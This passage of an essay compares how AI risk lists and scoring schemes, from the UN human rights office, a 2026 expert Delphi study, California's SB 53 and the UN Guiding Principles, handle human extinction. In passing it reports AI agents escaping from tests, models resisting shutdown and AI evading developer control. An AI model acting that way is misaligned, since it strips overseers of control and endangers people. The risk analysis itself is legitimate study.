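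Türk also did not treat AI as the leading priority, as a longtermist might. The AI passage is a small part of a half-hour speech about wars, executions, poverty and discrimination. Raja (2026) reports in *UN*, an account of the speech for the Third World Network, that Türk also insisted technology is no "magic wand" and spoke about European heatwaves that had killed an estimated 35,000 people that summer. On the welfare view with 10¹⁶ future lives, even a tiny risk of extinction would outweigh all of these harms. Türk evidently doesn't reason this way, but he considers the risk serious enough to raise with governments.

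He was not the first person in human rights to do so. In 2023 The Elders, a group of former leaders chaired by Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, cited the Center for AI Safety's statement with alarm and called for precaution. That July, *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), noted that some scientists considered uncontrolled AI at least as urgent an existential risk as climate change, nuclear war or a pandemic.

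### Do different ideas of harm explain the omissions?

The deaths of everyone now alive would be a grave harm on the rights, justice and welfare views, so someone who holds any of them can include extinction in a list of AI risks. Türk's speech is an example from the rights view, and the 2023 statement shows that a list can lead with extinction without mentioning later generations.

How people define harm affects how they arrange a list of risks. Someone who defines harm as the violation of a right will naturally use rights as headings, so extinction will not be one of them, whereas someone who measures harm by adding up losses will put extinction near the top. The UN taxonomy and the 2023 statement differ partly for this reason, though the UN and the statement's signatories would agree that extinction must not happen.

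People's views of why extinction is bad may also explain how strongly they insist on listing it. If the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives makes extinction incomparably worse than anything else, leaving it out is a glaring mistake. But a list that includes deadly misuse and dangerous malfunctions already covers most of what matters if extinction is terrible in the same way as other mass killing.

### Probability and evidence

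A person who considers extinction by AI almost impossible has a reason to leave it off a list of AI risks. Estimates of the probability vary widely, and the International AI Safety Report gives extinction a minor and disputed place largely because the experts could not agree on how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

Türk's statements suggest that evidence can change which risks go on a list. In February 2026 he told UN News (2026) that AI reminded him a little of Frankenstein's monster, something its makers no longer control. But his examples were hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar, addiction, disinformation and misogyny, all of which people had already experienced with social media. By September he was talking about systems that escape from tests. The Hugging Face incident had become public between those statements, and Katanich reports that Anthropic, Meta and other companies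 had disclosed similar incidents.

The order of events is consistent with Türk having come to see the danger as more likely, but it can't prove that he did. He had also just won a second term and was setting out his priorities for the next four years. The Elders raised the alarm in 2023, long before these incidents, so not everyone needed new evidence.

The omission of extinction from his office's 2023 taxonomy is harder to interpret. The office would have left it out whether it thought extinction improbable or quite likely in 2045, because it was mostly listing harms that people had observed or could expect soon.

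### What each list is for

A better test is to compare lists that the same person had a part in. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, which is only about extinction. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which mentions extinction as one disputed outcome. He also led one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, which requires companies to assess loss of control and does not list extinction. The lists probably differ because the documents had different purposes, not because his idea of harm changed. The statement needed only one sentence to draw attention to a danger. The governments behind the report needed an account of the evidence. Companies following the code need to know which properties of a model to test, and they can test whether it resists being shut down but not whether it causes extinction.

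The Center for AI Safety's two publications differ in the same way, and so do a report and a speech from Türk's office. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report, which the office published on 18 June 2026, less than three months before Türk's September speech. The report clarifies what human rights law requires of states throughout an AI system's life cycle, and its central concept is human rights due diligence. The office used the report to explain the law to governments, and Türk used the speech to try to alarm them into applying it.

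Safety-focused lists also omit some harms. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had separate sections on bias and privacy. The 2026 edition has neither, because its scope was narrowed to emerging risks at the frontier of AI. It would be hasty to conclude from this that Bengio and his colleagues no longer regard discrimination as a harm, or from Amnesty's report on training data that Amnesty doesn't care whether humanity survives.

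However, someone has to decide what a list is for. Türk's office could have written a taxonomy of the worst things AI might do, and the Center for AI Safety could have written its sentence about discrimination. Their choices presumably reflect what they consider harmful, how likely they think it is, and what each organisation exists to do. A list's purpose can explain why it omits extinction, but not why so many people with a human rights background choose to write lists with that kind of purpose.

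### The fear of distraction

Some people leave extinction out deliberately because they think discussing it distracts from present harms. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that a focus on hypothetical risks ignores actual harms such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They attributed this focus to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

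A milder version of the worry came up at a New York event in September 2026 with members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer is building the technology, so it has an interest in calmer discussion. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who has no such interest, objected that people talk about AI risk as though it were either existential or didn't really matter. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, and called for a rational global discussion that included the severity of the risks.

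Gebru and her colleagues think the wrong risks are getting the attention, while Ressa objects to exaggeration at both extremes. A list would meet Ressa's objection if it included extinction, stated how uncertain it was and gave it a proportionate place.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

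Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. Including extinction in a risk list therefore seems unlikely to make readers stop caring about discrimination.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks, but weaker evidence about institutions. Participants reported their concern soon after reading a few headlines, whereas critics also have in mind years of news coverage, lobbying and research funding. A survey participant can worry about both risks at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings on AI has to give up one on discrimination to hold one on extinction, however concerned its members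 are about both.

Some measures would serve both causes. *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November Türk told a summit in Geneva that power over AI was concentrated among a few tech barons. Gebru and her colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023, in the same reply that dismissed talk of existential risk. If governments required independent inspections of AI companies, inspectors could look for unlawfully collected data as well as for models that try to escape, though they would still have to decide how much time to spend on each.

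## How scoring scales and time limits change extinction's rank

Officials and companies that have to divide their time among many AI risks often begin by scoring each one on a severity scale, such as from negligible to catastrophic. They also usually look only a few years ahead. The scale and the short time limit can each lower extinction's rank, even if everyone involved thinks it would be the worst possible outcome.

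### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

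For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, human rights and damage to the environment. Three of the areas show how the scale works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor irregularities at most |
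| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

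Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
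|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order within the top five means little. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changes. These chances can't be added together because one disaster might count under several risks.

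Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. The panel also finished its work before AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, so its members might answer differently now.

Saeri and colleagues also doubt that the levels match across kinds of harm. A permanent authoritarian regime shares the top level with just over a million deaths, but they suggest the regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easy to count. Small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line.

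The thresholds treat a loss of $100 billion as being as bad as a million deaths, which values each life at $100,000. At $7 million per life, the lower of the US values used earlier, $100 billion equals about 14,000 deaths, which would only be "severe". An expert who put the chance of false information causing a catastrophe at 13% may therefore have expected large financial losses and very few deaths.

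### A million deaths and eight billion

Because the top level of physical harm includes an existential threat to humanity, extinction does have a place on the scale. But it gets a score of 5, the same as a disaster that kills just over a million people. Suppose that one risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people (plus one, to reach the top level), and another has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. If neither would otherwise do more than negligible harm, they compare as follows:

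| | 10% chance of a million deaths | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophic harm | 10% | 1% |
| Mean severity | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 82 million |
| Average chance of death per person | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 100 |

On both of the study's measures, the first risk ranks higher, although the second would kill 820 times as many people in expectation.

People who don't care about future generations can still object to this ranking, because the second risk threatens everyone's right to life and imposes a 1% chance of death on people who may gain nothing in return. Counting the future lives in Bostrom's estimate would widen the gap between the two risks.

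Averaging the levels causes a further distortion because it gives much less weight to rare disasters than averaging the losses would. For most of the financial scale, each step up multiplies the loss by about a hundred but adds only one point to the score.

This helps to explain why misalignment missed the top five. Experts thought misalignment more likely than false information to cause catastrophic harm, but they must have expected milder harm from it in the remaining cases, which lowered its average. If one in a hundred of the catastrophes they expected from misalignment killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.17%, or about 14 million expected deaths. If every catastrophe from false information killed a million people, the expected toll would be 128,000. Nobody asked the experts to divide up the top level of harm, so their answers can't show whether one in a hundred is a reasonable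 assumption.

### Why extinction has no row

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Most of its categories, as defined in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe either a source of risk, such as competition between developers, or a type of harm, such as loss of privacy. Extinction has no category of its own because it is a possible outcome of several others.

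The experts' written comments show how this spreads extinction across the table's categories. One expert, commenting on misalignment, imagined an AI system that controls laboratory experiments and creates a virus that leaks and kills humanity. Another, commenting on governance failure, argued that AI developers stand to make trillions of dollars but would never be held liable if their systems killed everyone. If someone deliberately used AI to design such a virus, the disaster could count as a weapons risk or as a dangerous capability, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap.

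Suppose an expert thinks that misalignment, weapons, competition and governance failure each have a separate 0.5% chance of leading to extinction. The total is 2%, but no row of the table shows it.

If the rows are sources of risk, extinction belongs among the levels of severity, because a separate row for it would count the same disasters twice, once under their source and once under their outcome. A sixth level for the death of everyone would let readers see how much each source contributes to the risk of extinction and roughly estimate the total.

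The study better addresses the justice view's concern about who creates a risk and who bears it. Experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies as the most responsible for dealing with them. Extinction would remove most of the difference in vulnerability between groups. One expert pointed out that reckless development at one AI company threatens the employees of every other.

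### What a five-year limit leaves out

The experts had to consider harm only up to September 2030, so a virus that killed everyone in 2040 would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts the institute surveyed put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's people at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. By these estimates, a 2030 limit includes about a seventeenth of the risk up to 2100. Fraud and discrimination are already happening, so a short limit lowers their scores much less.

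The limit also excludes later generations. If everyone died in 2029, the deaths would count, but the lives people might have lived after 2030 would not. A longtermist on the panel could not record the loss of those lives, which may be their main reason for fearing extinction.

Five years may also be too short for the AI systems that people associate with extinction to emerge. One expert expected smaller failures from many narrow AI agents in that time, not a single superintelligence, and so gave less extreme estimates for misalignment.

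Repeating the assessment every few years would partly solve the problem, because a danger would enter the ranking once it came within the time limit. But a panel with a five-year limit could rate the policy that kills everyone in 2300 as harmless at every assessment until 2295. That may be too late if prevention takes decades, or if an early decision is hard to reverse.

### How the UN Guiding Principles rank harms

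A company that followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights would rank extinction much higher. The Human Rights Council endorsed these voluntary principles in 2011. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address all its harms to human rights at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed.

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles, defines severity by scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one before the harm. A harm can be severe on just one of these criteria.

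Extinction would seem to rank highest on all three measures of severity, since it would kill everyone and leave nobody to compensate. There is also no top category that would group it with smaller disasters. The United Nations' official commentary describes severity as relative to the other harms a company has identified, so eight billion deaths would rank above one million because of their scope.

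Probability matters less under these principles than in most risk assessments. According to the guide, a low probability alone "cannot justify reducing the priority" of efforts to prevent a severe harm. A company choosing between the 10% chance of a million deaths and the 1% chance of extinction should therefore work on preventing extinction first.

Taken literally, this could mean addressing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction before a likely factory fire. The result resembles fanaticism, although it doesn't come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. The guide offers a way to avoid this result by describing due diligence as what a "reasonable and prudent" enterprise would do in the circumstances. Such an enterprise would probably not investigate every remote possibility.

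The guide defines a harm to human rights as something that removes or reduces an individual's ability to enjoy those rights, so extinction ranks high only because people who exist would die.

The criteria also can't rank a harm that is missing from the list, as extinction is from the UN human rights office's 2023 taxonomy.

### Thresholds in law and forecasting

California law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the Delphi study does. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Davis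 Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and that the law requires developers to disclose information about how they manage risk.

An event that kills 51 people and one that ends humanity both meet this definition. Treating them alike matters less here than in the Delphi study, because California uses the threshold to decide when developers have duties, not to rank risks. A low threshold brings more risks under the law, and measures that prevent an accident with 51 deaths may also prevent a far larger one.

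The limits on the type of event matter more for extinction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the harm must occur in a single incident, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The release of a virus that killed everyone would probably qualify, but a gradual extinction in which people lost control of their economies and had fewer and fewer children probably would not.

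Forecasters tend to set the threshold much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute sets it at the deaths of 10% of the world's people, or about 820 million today. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below their own panel's figures. The definitions explain some of this difference, but the tournaments also included forecasters who were generally less worried than specialists.

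| Standard | Where catastrophe begins | Deaths in extinction as a multiple of the threshold | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 8,200 | Five years |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 164 million | None, but one incident |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 10% of the world's people | 10 | Six months to 2100 |
| UN Guiding Principles | No threshold | – | None |

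The 10% threshold is a reasonable simplification for someone who counts only people now alive, since extinction would be at most ten times as bad as any other catastrophe in the category. But someone who accepts Parfit's comparison would consider extinction far worse than the other catastrophes it is grouped with.

Some thresholds also imply a price for a life. SB 53's threshold implies $20 million for each death or serious injury, 200 times the $100,000 implied by the Delphi scale. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds for smaller disasters is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. California's legislators probably didn't intend to set a price, but anyone who puts deaths and damage in the same category has to decide roughly how much damage is as bad as a death. Under the UN Guiding Principles, money counts as a remedy only if it can restore people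 to their earlier situation, which is impossible for the dead.

### Reasons for capped scales and short limits

Saeri and colleagues tested the survey on six experts and decided that extra levels on the scoring scale would make it more tiring without improving the answers much. They chose a five-year limit because experts could still draw on current trends, whereas a limit of 10 to 15 years would have added a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the results more useful.

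A cap also stops one person from dominating the result. Suppose 99 experts each see a 50% chance that a risk will kill a million people, and one sees a 1% chance that it will kill everyone. If we average their expected deaths, the 99 together contribute 495,000 deaths to the average, and the one contributes 820,000. On a capped scale, the one expert has no more influence than anyone else. The cap is sensible if that expert guessed, but a serious mistake if the expert noticed a danger that the others missed.

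It is also hard for experts to give meaningful answers about very small probabilities. Few people can reliably tell a 0.01% chance of extinction from a 0.1% chance, yet with 8.2 billion people alive, the difference is more than seven million expected deaths.

A capped score is good enough for deciding which risks need attention in the next few years, but deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction requires a separate estimate of its probability over a longer period. Asking the experts for both would add only a few questions.

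The Forecasting Research Institute has started to automate part of this work by collecting forecasts from four leading language models for many thresholds and dates. In September 2026, the models' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.
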